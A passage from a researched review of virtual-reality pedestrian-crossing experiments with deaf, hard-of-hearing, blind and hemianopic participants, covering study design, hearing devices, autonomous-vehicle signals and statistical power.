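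Researchers should also record participants' hearing devices. Everyone in the DHH group of the noise experiment used hearing aids or an implant, as did 13 of the 16 in the first experiment, so the results mostly describe device users. Xu and colleagues cite estimates that only about one in five people who would benefit from a hearing aid uses one, and that 1.3% of severely or profoundly deaf people in the UK have an implant. They recommend that future studies note the brand, model and main functions of each device, and which functions are switched on. Many hearing aids have separate programmes for quiet rooms and noisy streets, so researchers can't tell what the wearer hears from the model alone.

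### Instructions for someone in a headset

In both experiments, a BSL interpreter was in the room for participants who signed. But a participant wearing a headset cannot see the interpreter, and the researchers do not explain in either account of the procedure how they dealt with this. The participant can still sign to the interpreter, but the headset covers the eyebrows, which BSL signers use to mark questions.

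Lip-reading works poorly even before participants put on the headset, because only about 30% of words are visible on the lips, according to Smashing Magazine. The table compares other ways to communicate with signers.

| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing before the headset goes on | Participants can ask questions in BSL | No help if something unexpected happens later |
| Headset cameras that show the room | Participants see the interpreter without taking the headset off | Interrupts the street scene, and fast signing may be blurred |
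| Text in the scene | Quick, and the same for every reader | Harder for signers who are not comfortable with English |
| Filmed signing in the scene | The same for every signer | Can't answer questions |
| Agreed stop signal | Works immediately | Carries only one message |

Researchers need more than one way to communicate with deaf and hard of hearing participants. The briefing can cover the whole task, including the eye-tracker calibration, in which participants look at a series of targets. Practice crossings then show whether they have understood. Between trials, the researcher can switch to the headset's cameras, such as those on the Varjo XR-4, so that participants can see the interpreter answer their questions. Text or signing displayed in the headset should disappear before the cars arrive, because a panel that stayed in view during a crossing would attract some of the gaze that the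 researchers are measuring, and only in the group that needs the panel.

A researcher can shout to stop a hearing participant from walking into a wall, but needs a visual or physical signal for a deaf participant. The software could replace the whole street with a plain colour that the participant has learnt means "stand still". A tap on the shoulder also works, but it can startle someone who can't see who is next to them, so the researcher should ask beforehand whether touch is acceptable. Participants also need their own signal for stopping the session, and it should look different from the gesture they would use to stop a car.

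Hearing participants can ask a question and get an answer during a crossing, but signers usually can't, so answering questions gives hearing participants more help. The simplest rule is to answer no questions until the crossing is over, except in an emergency.

### Sound and hearing devices

Xu and colleagues played all sounds through the headset's built-in speakers. Headphones or earphones would have got in the way of hearing aids and implants and might have been uncomfortable. The headset's strap can cause similar problems, because many hearing aids sit behind the ear and an implant has an external part held to the scalp by a magnet. Participants should adjust the headset themselves and then check that their devices still work.

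Built-in speakers have drawbacks too. They are small, so they tend to reproduce low frequencies weakly. Many people with hearing loss hear low frequencies best, and two DHH participants in the noise experiment thought a deeper voice might be easier to hear than the car's high-pitched one. A headset could make such a voice seem less helpful than it would be on a real car. Loudness can also differ between the ear canal and a hearing aid's microphones behind the ear, so researchers should measure it at both.

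In the first experiment, participants who wore hearing aids or an implant set them to the mode they normally use outdoors. One person left her implant off because she used it only indoors, and two people with hearing loss had no device. Letting participants use their devices as they would on the street is sensible for a study of everyday crossing, but the same virtual car then sounds different to every participant, and the researcher doesn't know what any of them hears. A study of the signal itself could add trials in which everyone uses the same type of device programme, but those trials would not represent an ordinary walk.

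Noise filtering in hearing aids can remove the sound that a study is testing. Many hearing aids recognize speech partly by its loudness, which rises and falls with the syllables, and turn down steadier sounds such as traffic and machinery. In the noise experiment, the bell rang for 1.1 seconds at a time, with pauses that lasted 0.3 seconds while the car slowed and 1 second once it had stopped. Three DHH participants' hearing aids filtered the bell out as background noise, especially on the loud street.

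The same thing may well happen outdoors, which would make it a weakness of the bell, but the simulation could also be causing it. Many hearing aids use two microphones to detect where a sound comes from, and favour sounds from the front. In the headset, every sound comes from the speakers beside the ears, wherever the virtual car is, so the aid may filter it differently than it would outdoors. To find out, researchers could play the bell and the street noise from loudspeakers several metres away, with the same participants and the same hearing-aid programme.

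Some hearing aids can receive sound wirelessly from a computer. Streaming the car's sound this way would make it much easier to hear, but would bypass the hearing aids' microphones and probably some of their filtering. Streaming is therefore useful for spoken instructions but unsuitable for the car's signals, unless the researchers are studying a car that can transmit to hearing aids.

When a participant reports hearing nothing, the sound may have been too quiet or the participant may have been too busy to notice it. Xu and colleagues tried to find out which explanation applied to two signers who had not heard the car's speech. After the experiment, the researchers replayed the speech to both through a headset, and one could hear it. They suspect inattentional deafness, a failure to notice sounds while concentrating on a demanding visual task.

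That is plausible, but this participant now also knew there was something to listen for. A better check would replay the message in the same street, with the same volume and background noise, while the participant stands still. Some trials should contain no message, to show how often the participant reports hearing one that wasn't played. The check has to come at the end because it draws attention to the speech.

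### Peripheral vision

Psychologists have found that people who have been deaf since birth or early childhood often notice events at the edge of their vision better than hearing people do. The advantage is in attention rather than eyesight, and much of the evidence comes from people who grew up signing. Researchers can't assume that everyone in a DHH group has this advantage. Only four of the 16 DHH participants in Xu and colleagues' first experiment and three of the 11 in the noise experiment preferred BSL. Someone who lost their hearing at 60 may not have the advantage, so researchers should record when each person's hearing loss began.

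A headset removes the part of the view where such an advantage would help most. People can normally see movement across about 200 degrees, while the Varjo XR-4 shows 120, or 60 degrees on each side. Suppose a pedestrian looks straight across the road and the middle of the near lane is 2.5 m in front of them. A car approaching from the side comes into the headset's view when its distance along the road is

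2.5 × tan(60°) = 4.3 m

To see a car 20 m away in the headset, a pedestrian has to turn their head at least 23 degrees towards it, because the car is 83 degrees to the side. If they keep looking straight ahead, the car comes into view only when it is about 4 m up the road, a distance it covers in about a third of a second at 45 km/h. On a real street, the same pedestrian could detect the car's movement much earlier without turning their head.

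A headset also cuts off the edges of hearing participants' view, but they can still hear the car coming, so it may exaggerate the difference between the groups. The narrow view might also partly explain why DHH participants looked at the AV for longer in the first experiment, although Xu and colleagues suspect caution. Comparing the same people in a headset and in a CAVE with side screens would help test this. A cheaper test is to turn off the sound for hearing participants on some trials. If their gaze and head movements then resemble those of the DHH group, the difference probably comes from the lack of sound combined with the narrow view, not from a lasting difference in how deaf people watch traffic.

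### Balance and cybersickness

The inner ear contains the organs of both hearing and balance, so some causes of deafness also affect balance. *Perceptions of Speed and Risk* describes how pedestrians predict their own path across a road by combining what they see with signals from the balance organs and sensations from their feet. On the platform that Xu's group used, people walk on the spot, so they see the street move past but their balance organs don't register forward movement.

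The effect on someone with a balance disorder is difficult to predict. They may have learnt to rely less on their balance organs, so the missing signal may affect them less than it affects other people. However, people with poor balance often steady themselves by sight, and the headset hides the floor and walls of the room. If the virtual picture lags behind their movements, they could fall.

Greater hearing loss doesn't always mean a higher risk of cybersickness. People whose balance organs don't work at all seldom get motion sickness, apparently because they have no balance signal to conflict with what they see. People with partial or intermittent balance problems may react quite differently. Researchers should ask every participant about dizziness, falls and known balance disorders, since a standard question about car sickness could miss these problems. Hearing participants need the same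 questions because balance problems also become more common with age.

Participants who report a problem could take a single step on a solid floor instead of walking on the platform. But Qi and Menozzi found that stepping can make people accept much shorter gaps, so either everyone in the study would have to step or the researchers would have to analyse the steppers separately.

### Questionnaires and interviews

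The noise experiment took about 60 minutes for English users and 90 to 120 minutes for sign language users. Xu and colleagues attribute the extra time to the questionnaires and the interview. Participants gave 20 ratings after each of the six conditions, or 120 before the final questions. Each set of 20 had one rating for mental load, six for trust and understandability, four for perceived safety and nine for acceptance. If these ratings accounted for all the extra time, each would have taken 15 to 30 seconds longer through an interpreter.

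A two-hour session tires both participants and the interpreter, who needs breaks or a colleague to take turns with. Longer questionnaires also mean that signers give their last ratings later after the crossing than other participants do. Removing questions only for signers would make the groups harder to compare. It would be better to shorten the questionnaire for everybody or spread the conditions over two visits, with the same breaks for both groups.

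A signed question may also not measure the same thing as the English one. The safety scale rates anxious–relaxed and agitated–calm separately. An interpreter has to find signs that distinguish the two pairs, and may choose different signs in the sixth condition than in the first. Two interpreters may also choose different signs.

A filmed BSL translation of the questionnaire keeps the wording the same for every participant, and participants can watch it and mark their own answers. To prepare it, one translator produces a BSL version, another person translates it back into English without having seen the original, and the team resolves any differences. Deaf signers then explain what they think each question means. Health researchers have developed BSL versions of questionnaires on depression and anxiety, so this is feasible, though it takes more work than hiring an interpreter for the day.

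Even a careful translation may shift the answers. Statisticians check for this with tests of measurement invariance, which examine whether answers to each question relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in both languages. These tests usually need hundreds of people, and only three participants in the noise experiment preferred BSL. Researchers with a small sample can instead repeat the analysis without the signers and see whether the result changes.

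If the translation makes signers' safety scores one point too high in every condition, the error cancels out when the researcher compares a bell with no bell, because each signer's two scores are too high by the same amount. It doesn't cancel out when the researcher compares DHH with hearing participants. With three signers among 11 DHH participants, it would raise the DHH average by 3/11, or about 0.27 points. Conclusions about which signal people prefer are therefore more reliable than conclusions about which group feels safer.

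In the first experiment, software transcribed the interviews and a researcher corrected the text. For a participant who signed, such a transcript contains the interpreter's English rather than the participant's own words. Researchers who want to quote signers or analyse their phrasing should film the signing and have a second fluent signer check the translation. Gür and colleagues did not need an interpreter because their interviewers were fluent in sign language.

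Asking participants only whether they could hear the car's message treats different experiences as the same. In the noise experiment, some DHH participants caught part of the message, and one heard a voice but could not make out the words. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking separately whether participants noticed a sound, whether they recognised it as speech, and what it said.

### Visual substitutes for sound

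Designers of virtual reality can replace sound with captions, vibration or icons that point towards its source. DO-IT's *Accessibility for Deaf and Hard of Hearing (DHH)*, a University of Washington guide, notes that changes made for DHH people can also help older adults and non-native speakers. In a game, these changes are meant to give deaf players the information that everyone else gets, but in a crossing experiment they can spoil the test, because real streets don't have captions.

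| What hearing participants hear | Possible substitute | Effect on the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and questions | Text or filmed signing between trials | Harmless if the content is the same |
| A warning to stop walking | The street turns into a plain colour | Harmless, because the trial is over |
| A car approaching from the side | An arrow at the edge of the view | Tells deaf participants about a car they might have missed on a street |
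| The car's spoken message | A caption | Turns a test of speech into a test of text |
| Conversation and building work | An icon for background noise | Adds a distraction that real streets don't have |

Captioning the car's speech can distort the results, which is easy to overlook because the car may already display similar text. In the first experiment, two signers could hear that the car was making a sound but could usually understand it only when the car also displayed text. A caption floating in the scene would have given them the same help in every condition with speech, and the researchers might have wrongly concluded that profoundly deaf people benefit from a talking car.

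A substitute is appropriate when researchers want to test the substitute itself. One DHH participant in the first experiment suggested a bracelet or smartwatch that vibrates. An experiment could give one to every participant, hearing or DHH, and switch it on in half of the trials. In the simulation, it should vibrate only after a real car would have had time to detect the pedestrian and send its message. Participants also need to practice with it on a street where some cars do not stop, so that they learn what the vibration means before the researchers measure whether it helps.

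## What virtual reality studies with deaf and hard of hearing pedestrians have found

Nearly everything known about how deaf and hard of hearing (DHH) people cross a virtual street in front of AVs comes from two experiments by Xu's group. Birmingham City University's *BCU launches project to help keep deaf and hard of hearing pedestrians* (2024) describes the project's aim as helping manufacturers design driverless cars that don't endanger these pedestrians. In the first experiment, visual signals improved ratings from both DHH and hearing participants. In the second, which examined background noise, adding a bell or voice improved ratings from hearing participants but not from DHH participants. Both results are useful to designers, but the comparisons between DHH and hearing people are much weaker than the comparisons between signals.

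### How focus groups narrowed the choice

Before building the first experiment, Xu and colleagues showed videos of six visual designs to 12 people in two focus groups. Six had hearing loss, from mild loss in one ear to profound deafness in both. The other six worked on car displays, accessibility or related research. The participants discussed the designs for about two and a half hours, then rated them and ranked them from 1 (best) to 6.

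The light strip came first with an average rank of 2.25, followed by text (2.50), the symbol (2.58), the road projection (3.42), the smiling face (4.75) and the light that points at the pedestrian (5.50). Participants also thought the pointing light would take more mental effort than the strip (15.92 against 7.00 on the 21-point scale).

These averages combine ratings from the people with hearing loss and the professionals, so they don't show which design DHH people preferred. The participants had also just spent hours listening to each other's opinions, which probably made their ratings more alike. The projection did not rank significantly below the top three, and Xu and colleagues left it out of the virtual street partly to keep the sessions short.

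Participants wanted the car to show more than one visual signal at once. Someone who is colour-blind could rely on a word or symbol, someone with dyslexia could rely on a light, and one signal would still work if the other broke. The experiment followed this advice and always showed the text or symbol together with the strip, so it can't show whether the strip adds anything to a car that already displays text.

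### Visual signals and speech

The 16 DHH and 16 hearing participants each crossed the road under four visual settings, with and without speech. They stepped into the road after an average of 7.10 seconds when the car showed no visual signal, and significantly sooner with each of the three visual signals, after averages of 6.03 to 6.36 seconds.

Speech raised average trust from 3.74 to 4.08, usefulness from 0.96 to 1.29 and perceived safety from 1.17 to 1.68. It did not significantly change step-in time or how long people looked at the car. Speech helped most when the strip and display were dark, raising usefulness by 0.77 points, compared with 0.15 points when they showed light and text.

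None of the ratings differed significantly between the two groups overall, but the groups responded somewhat differently to the visual signals, as these averages show.

| Visual signal | Usefulness, hearing | Usefulness, DHH | Safety, hearing | Safety, DHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| Light strip | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.63 | 0.96 |
| Light strip and text | 1.59 | 1.44 | 2.38 | 1.87 |
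| Light strip and symbol | 1.35 | 1.60 | 1.95 | 2.07 |

In Xu and colleagues' study, the light strip on its own raised average perceived safety by 1.03 points in both groups, from 0.60 to 1.63 among hearing participants and from −0.07 to 0.96 among DHH participants. Only the hearing group's increase was statistically significant. They conclude that the strip made hearing participants feel safer but not DHH participants, which the equal increases don't support. The averages better support a difference in usefulness, which rose by 0.84 points in the DHH group and 0.37 in the hearing group.

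The only overall difference between the groups was in how long they looked at the AV, which averaged 4.95 seconds per crossing for DHH participants and 3.32 seconds for hearing participants (p = 0.047). Xu and colleagues suspect that the DHH group was being cautious. In the interviews, two DHH participants said they checked everything before crossing, including the far lane, and no hearing participant described doing so.

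A p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence here because Xu and colleagues compared the groups on 13 measures. If the groups were the same and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 49% (1 − 0.95¹³). The measures overlap, so the true figure is somewhat different, but one significant result out of 13 is not surprising. The result would be more convincing if the researchers had named total gaze on the car as their main measure in advance, or if the second experiment had repeated the finding, which it did not.

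### A bell or a voice against background noise

In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the strip and text on in every condition and varied the sound. Eleven DHH and 25 hearing people crossed a quiet street and a loud street with a bell, speech or no added sound.

The loud street lowered average trust from 3.73 to 3.55, usefulness from 0.65 to 0.26 and perceived safety from 1.59 to 1.19, and raised mental load. It had no significant overall effect on gaze, step-in time or early steps. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tapiro and colleagues, which found that city noise made people choose shorter gaps and take longer to decide. They point out that Tapiro's noises were sudden, such as sirens and shop alarms, while their own were fairly constant. The task may matter as much, since Xu's participants waited for a car that was going to stop, so they had no real gap to judge.

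Noise removed most of the benefit of speech. Perceived safety with speech averaged 2.00 on the quiet street and 1.24 on the loud one. The averages without added sound work out at 1.11 and 0.97. Speech therefore added about 0.9 points on the quiet street but less than 0.3 on the loud one, where drivers, shoppers and builders would also draw a pedestrian's attention. With the bell, perceived safety averaged 1.66 on the quiet street and 1.36 on the loud one. (The paper also gives an overall bell average of 1.15, which must be an error, because 1.66 and 1.36 average 1.51.)

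The difference between the DHH and hearing groups was larger. Xu and colleagues report all the hearing group's averages in the table below but only two of the DHH group's, for the usefulness of the bell and of speech. The other DHH averages are calculated from the hearing group's averages and the averages for all 36 people.

| Rating | Group | No added sound | Bell | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
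| Trust (1 to 5) | Hearing | 3.36 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| | DHH | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Usefulness (−2 to +2) | Hearing | 0.04 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| | DHH | −0.2 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | Hearing | 0.96 | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| | DHH | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Mental load (lower is better) | Hearing | 6.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| | DHH | 4.6 | 5.3 | 6.0 |

Added sound improved all four ratings in the hearing group. In the DHH group, the ratings barely moved and mental load rose slightly, but Xu and colleagues report no significant change. This time, the effect of sound differed significantly between the groups for all four ratings. In the rankings, 24 of the 25 hearing participants put the car without added sound last, compared with four of the 11 DHH participants.

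In the first experiment, by contrast, speech raised ratings with no detectable difference between the groups. The results may differ because the DHH group in the second experiment had more severe hearing loss. All 11 had severe or profound loss in at least one ear, compared with ten of the 16 in the first. Speech could also add more information in the first experiment, where some cars showed no visual signal.

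### Who heard the signals

In the first experiment, all 16 hearing participants heard the car speak, but only nine of the 16 deaf and hard of hearing participants said they could hear it. Three others struggled to make out the speech. The remaining four were the signers. Two of them heard a sound but didn't understand it, and two heard nothing.

Xu and colleagues reported audibility in more detail in the second experiment.

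| Hearing loss (left; right) | Preferred language | Bell, quiet | Bell, loud | Speech, quiet | Speech, loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate; severe | English | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate; severe | English | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Severe; severe | English | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Severe; severe | English | No | No | Yes | No |
| Severe; severe | English | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Profound; severe | English | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
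| Severe; profound | English | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Profound; profound | English | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Profound; profound | BSL | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Profound; profound | BSL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Profound; profound | BSL | No | No | No | No |

Two of the 11 heard both signals at both noise levels, compared with 21 of the 25 hearing participants. The other four hearing participants missed only the bell on the loud street.

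The severity of participants' hearing loss poorly predicted what they heard. One of the two people who heard everything was profoundly deaf in both ears, while another with the same degree of loss heard nothing and said in the interview that he couldn't hear even a lorry's reversing alarm. Differences between participants' hearing aids and implants probably explain some of this variation. Manufacturers therefore can't assume that everyone with moderate loss will hear a voice, or that nobody with profound loss will.

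On the loud street, six of the 11 DHH participants heard the bell and five heard the speech, but only two heard both. A car that alternated the two sounds might have reached nine of them. Nobody has tested that combination, and it could also be more irritating than either sound alone.

These answers come from interviews after all 12 crossings, so participants had to recall what they heard in each condition. A "yes" for speech could also mean that someone heard only part of the message. Asking after each crossing would give much more reliable answers. The researchers could then check whether the bell and speech raised ratings among the DHH participants who heard them. If they did, the problem would be audibility, and if not, these participants may have little use for sound when the car already shows text.

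### The signer who heard the car only afterwards

Xu and colleagues replayed the message after the crossings, and one of the two signers who had heard nothing in the first experiment did hear it. The researchers suspect inattentional deafness, in which a difficult visual task can use up so much of a person's attention that they don't notice a sound that reaches the ear. In laboratory experiments, people with normal hearing also miss a quiet tone more often while making a hard visual judgement than while making an easy one.

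All 16 hearing participants noticed the speech while crossing, so concentration alone was not enough to make them miss it. Hearing loss and attention may both have played a part, because a faint message is easier to miss when someone is concentrating on a visual task that matters to them, such as crossing a road.

The explanation could also be simpler, because one of the two signers had her implant switched off while crossing. If she was the one who heard the replay, and she had switched the implant back on by then, attention may have played no part. Xu and colleagues don't report which signer heard the replay or what that person was wearing.

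A direct test would keep the sound the same and vary how much participants have to watch. They could wait for the same talking car on an empty street and in dense traffic that adds no noise, with the same devices switched on. If they noticed the message less often in traffic, attention would be the likely cause. This matters for safety because a pedestrian who can hear a signal in a quiet demonstration might still miss it when crossing.

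### Age or hearing

The DHH participants were much older than the hearing participants. Their average age was 45.6 in the first experiment, compared with 25.6 for the hearing group, and 53.7 in the second, compared with 26.4. Eight of the 11 DHH participants in the second experiment were older than the oldest hearing participant, who was 35.

Age alone could explain several of the group differences. Older people may take longer to judge an approaching car, need longer to read a display, or be less at ease in a headset. It is hard to say how large these effects are with external signals. Lee, Madigan and Wang (2026), in *Crossing in the dark*, note that much of the research on such signals has focused on younger pedestrians.

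Hearing remains a plausible explanation for the longer gaze. Oberfeld and colleagues found that people use a car's sound to judge when it will arrive, even when they can see the car clearly. Hearing participants could therefore have kept track of the AV with fewer looks. The DHH group would look longer under either explanation, so the gaze data can't distinguish between them.

The age difference between the groups doesn't affect the finding that the light strip made people step out sooner, because every participant experienced every signal. It could explain why a bell or voice helped hearing participants more, since older people might benefit less from extra sounds whether or not they are deaf. Audibility is the likelier reason, though, because many DHH participants said they couldn't hear the sounds.

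Adjusting statistically for age won't solve the problem. Only three DHH participants in the second experiment were in the hearing group's age range, so the adjustment would rely on guesses about how hearing people of 60 or 70 behave. Researchers should instead recruit older hearing people, ideally pairing each DHH participant with a hearing one of about the same age. They should also test these older participants' hearing, because many people lose some hearing with age without noticing.

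Xu and colleagues could also get a first indication from their existing data by plotting gaze time against age within the first DHH group, whose members were between 21 and 77. If the younger members also watched the car for a long time, age would be a less likely explanation. The plot would not settle the matter, because only six members were under 30, and three of them had normal hearing in one ear.

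### What groups of this size can detect

Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall ratings between the groups in the first experiment, but they could have missed a substantial one. A standard calculation shows how large a difference has to be before an experiment will usually find it:

detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

SD is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of participants' average scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is 2.8 × SD × 0.354, or 0.99 standard deviations, with 16 people in each group, and 1.01 standard deviations with groups of 11 and 25.

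Differences as large as one standard deviation are rare in this kind of research. If the groups really differed by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 16 people in each group would detect the difference less than 30% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, researchers would need about 63 people in each group.

In the first experiment, perceived safety averaged 1.64 in the hearing group and 1.21 in the DHH group across the four visual conditions. This difference of 0.43 points was not significant, but the only slightly larger effect of speech, an increase of 0.51 points, was highly significant. The experiment was much better at detecting the effect of speech because it compared the same person's ratings with and without speech. DHH pedestrians may well feel less safe in front of an AV than hearing pedestrians, but this experiment was too small to tell.

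The gaze result is uncertain for the same reason. The difference of 1.63 seconds has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 3.2 seconds, calculated from the published test result. This interval is approximate because Xu and colleagues ran the test on ranks. DHH participants may look at the car for a moment longer or for twice as long. Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they find, because only the larger estimates reach significance.

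If DHH people do look 1.63 seconds longer, an experiment with groups of 11 and 25 people would miss that difference about half the time, so the second experiment does not refute the gaze difference either.

To show that two groups are alike, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say half a point of trust, and then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. Most laboratories would need several times as many DHH participants as either experiment had. Laboratories in different cities could use the same virtual street and pool their data, which is more realistic than expecting one team to find 63 DHH volunteers who can all travel to Birmingham.

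### Whether some people took part twice

Some DHH participants may have taken part in both experiments, so the total number of people may be lower than 27, the sum of the two samples. Four of the 11 people in the second experiment match somebody in the first on age, sex, hearing loss in each ear, preferred language and use of a hearing device. Two more match on everything except age, and are a year older in the second experiment.

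Xu and colleagues don't say whether anyone took part in both experiments. The matches could be coincidences, but it would be unsurprising if some people took part twice, because the team used the same recruitment methods for both experiments and funded them from the same Royal Society grant. If all six matches are repeat participants, the experiments had 21 DHH participants in total.

An overlap in participants would make agreement between the two experiments weaker evidence, though it would not invalidate either one. It could also affect the second experiment's results, because more than half of its DHH group would already have practised on the walking platform and learnt what the pulsing strip and text meant. They might have needed to watch the car less than newcomers, which could help explain why the gaze difference disappeared. Some hearing participants may also have returned, but the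 papers don't list them individually.

One possible match between participants in the two experiments bears on the question of attention. By elimination, the participant in the first experiment was the signer who wore a hearing device and heard nothing. In the second, a person with the same profile heard both the bell and the speech, even on the loud street. If they are the same person, something other than hearing loss must have changed. The first car played each message only once, while the second repeated "I'm stopping" three times and then "I'm stopped" until the participant had crossed the lane. Someone who had taken part in the first experiment would also have known that the cars might talk.

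Researchers can prevent this uncertainty by stating how many participants returned, giving each one the same code in both papers, and repeating the analysis without them.

No virtual crossing experiment with DHH pedestrians seems to have appeared since Xu and colleagues published theirs in April 2026. The closest work is *SoundWeAR* (2026), from the same conference, which explores how augmented-reality glasses could turn outdoor sounds such as sirens and approaching vehicles into visual cues. The project began with four workshops, each with a DHH participant, a social worker and a designer. It studies what the glasses should show and doesn't measure how people cross in front of AVs.

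### Advice for designers of external signals

Xu and colleagues recommend a light strip with text as a starting point. Participants said they noticed the strip while the car was far away and looked at the text display as the car came closer, and the gaze recordings fit this account. The strip needs the text because eight people said they could not understand it on its own. Thirty of the 32 participants liked the text, though one signer pointed out that English is not the preferred language of some deaf people, and another participant doubted that anyone could read it from a distance.

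They advise against symbols that look like traffic signs. Their display showed a standing figure while the car slowed and a walking figure once it had stopped. Fourteen people found the symbol unclear, especially the standing figure. Seven treated the symbol as a traffic sign and took the walking figure as advice to cross, which the focus groups had wanted to avoid.

The ratings support text over symbols less strongly than the recommendation implies. The DHH group rated the symbol slightly higher than text for both usefulness and safety, while the hearing group preferred text. Across both groups, 19 participants ranked the symbol first and 12 ranked text first. The differences in ratings are small, but they are a reason to keep looking for a symbol that shows what the car is doing, such as a car behind a stop line. Signers should be among the first to test it.

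Spoken and written messages should use the same plain words. In the first experiment, the display showed "SLOWING" while the voice said "I'm deaccelerating". One participant with severe hearing loss caught "stopped" but not "deaccelerating". Two of the signers used the display to make sense of the speech, and identical words would also help people who do this.

Designers should also consider what a message means when somebody hears only part of it. In the second experiment, a DHH participant heard only "stop" from the message "I'm stopped". A pedestrian could easily take this as an order to stay on the pavement, or to halt in the middle of the lane. Testing each fragment as well as the whole message would reveal such problems before the car is on the road.

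Some DHH participants saw value in sound. As a group, they rated it as less necessary than hearing participants did (4.27 against 5.36 out of 7), and seven of the 11 said they could cross without it. One who was profoundly deaf in both ears said that sound confirmed what he could already see, and three DHH participants in the first experiment thought it would help blind people. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping sound as an addition to visual signals, and working with hearing-aid makers so that devices either deliver the whole message or remove it entirely.

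## Participants with other disabilities

Few researchers have used virtual reality to test pedestrians with disabilities other than hearing loss, and even fewer have included AVs. A spoken message may be the only signal a blind pedestrian gets from an AV, whereas many deaf pedestrians can do without one. Each group also has trouble with a different part of the simulator, so a laboratory that has adapted its virtual street for deaf participants will have to adapt it again for wheelchair users.

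### Blind and low-vision people

*Towards Inclusive External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Pedestrians with Vision Impairments* (Colley, Walch and colleagues, 2020) began with a workshop in which blind and low-vision people assessed existing sound designs for AVs and liked speech best. In the virtual reality study that followed, messages with more content seemed to reduce mental load, according to a summary by Xu and colleagues.

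A sighted person who hears "stopping" can see which car the message came from and how far away that car is. A blind person has to work this out unless the message includes it, which may be why longer messages helped. But at about 2.5 words a second, a twelve-word message lasts almost five seconds, longer than the Alcalá car took to brake hard from 30 km/h to a stop.

The picture is irrelevant to a participant with no sight, so the experiment's validity depends on whether the virtual car sounds as if it is where the software puts it. People judge direction partly by how much later a sound reaches one ear than the other. For a source at an angle θ from straight ahead,

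time difference ≈ (r / c) × (θ + sin θ)

Here r is the radius of the head (about 8.75 cm), c is the speed of sound and θ is in radians. Suppose a pedestrian faces the road, with the middle of the near lane 2.5 m ahead. A car 20 m up the road is 83 degrees to the side, and its sound reaches the far ear 0.62 milliseconds after the near ear. At 10 m, the angle is 76 degrees and the delay is 0.59 milliseconds. The direction has barely changed, so the listener has to follow the car's approach mainly by how much louder it gets. A simulator that gets loudness wrong therefore misleads blind participants about the car's distance.

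A car in front of a listener and a car behind can produce the same difference in arrival time between the two ears. Listeners tell them apart by turning their heads and by the way their outer ears filter the sound. Ear shape varies from person to person, but software often applies one standard filter to everybody. To check how well participants can locate the virtual car, researchers could ask them to point at it, then at a loudspeaker outdoors, and compare the errors.

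A cane user finds the kerb and the textured paving by touch. A flat laboratory floor has neither, and on a walking platform the cane may catch on the frame. Researchers can lay a real kerb and a textured mat exactly where the virtual ones are, and let people walk across the room. Guide dogs are harder to accommodate. They are trained to refuse to step out in front of a car, but a dog in a laboratory can't see the virtual traffic, so it has no reason to refuse. Leaving the dog outside doesn't solve the problem, because the owner then has to cross without their usual guide.

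Many people with impaired vision have some sight, so visual signals matter to them too. In *An Inclusive Design Approach to Integrating an External Human Machine*, Roksic studied the visual side of vehicle signals with 27 people with various types of impairment. A headset can hide the difference between people with low vision and fully sighted people. Normal eyesight resolves details of about one sixtieth of a degree, but even the Varjo XR-4 has only about 32 columns of pixels per degree. People with sharp eyesight therefore lose detail in the headset, while some people with low vision lose none, so the two groups may perform more alike than they would on a street.

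### People who have lost half of their visual field

Hemianopia is the loss of half of the visual field, usually after a stroke or another brain injury. In *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia* (2025), Postuma and colleagues compared 18 people who had lost half or a quarter of their visual field with 18 people of similar age with unimpaired vision. For another 18 people, the headset simulated the loss with a grey area that moved with their eyes and covered the part of the visual field that a matched patient had lost. The average age was about 61.

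Participants wore an HTC Vive Pro Eye headset and walked across a virtual two-lane road. Conventional cars approached from both sides, first at 30 km/h and later at 50 km/h. The gaps between cars started at three seconds and grew in half-second steps. Participants crossed four times at each speed, except for one person with real hemianopia, who completed only the 30 km/h trials because of a walking impairment.

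People with real hemianopia took longer to cross than those with unimpaired vision when the cars drove at 30 km/h, and people with simulated hemianopia took longer at 50 km/h. The groups did not differ significantly in the gaps they chose, when they started, the time left before the next car arrived or where they looked. The table shows how many people in each group had at least one virtual collision.

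| Group | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Real hemianopia | 8 of 18 | 8 of 17 |
| Simulated hemianopia | 4 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Unimpaired vision | 5 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

Postuma and colleagues conclude that people with hemianopia compensated for their slower walking, some by choosing longer gaps and others by starting sooner. That may be true of individuals, but the experiment was too small to show that the groups were equally safe. With 18 people in each group, a comparison of two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.93 standard deviations or more.

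The lack of a difference in looking behaviour is even less informative. Pundlik and colleagues found that on real streets, people with hemianopia look towards their blind side more often than towards their seeing side. In the virtual street, the researchers always kept the next car equally far away on the left and right so that people with left and right hemianopia would get the same information. This also meant that participants could judge both lanes by looking only towards their seeing side. A street with different gaps on each side would make people search the blind side.

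Postuma and colleagues warn that people perceive speed and depth poorly in a headset and that its view, about 90 degrees across in their study, is too narrow. They left out measures such as the size of head movements, because a narrow view makes people turn their heads when they would normally move only their eyes. All three groups accepted shorter gaps at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h, which the researchers attribute partly to poor speed perception. The order of the trials may also have contributed, since the faster cars always came second, when people had more practice and perhaps less patience. The researchers advise comparing the groups only with each other and not treating the values as real-road behaviour.

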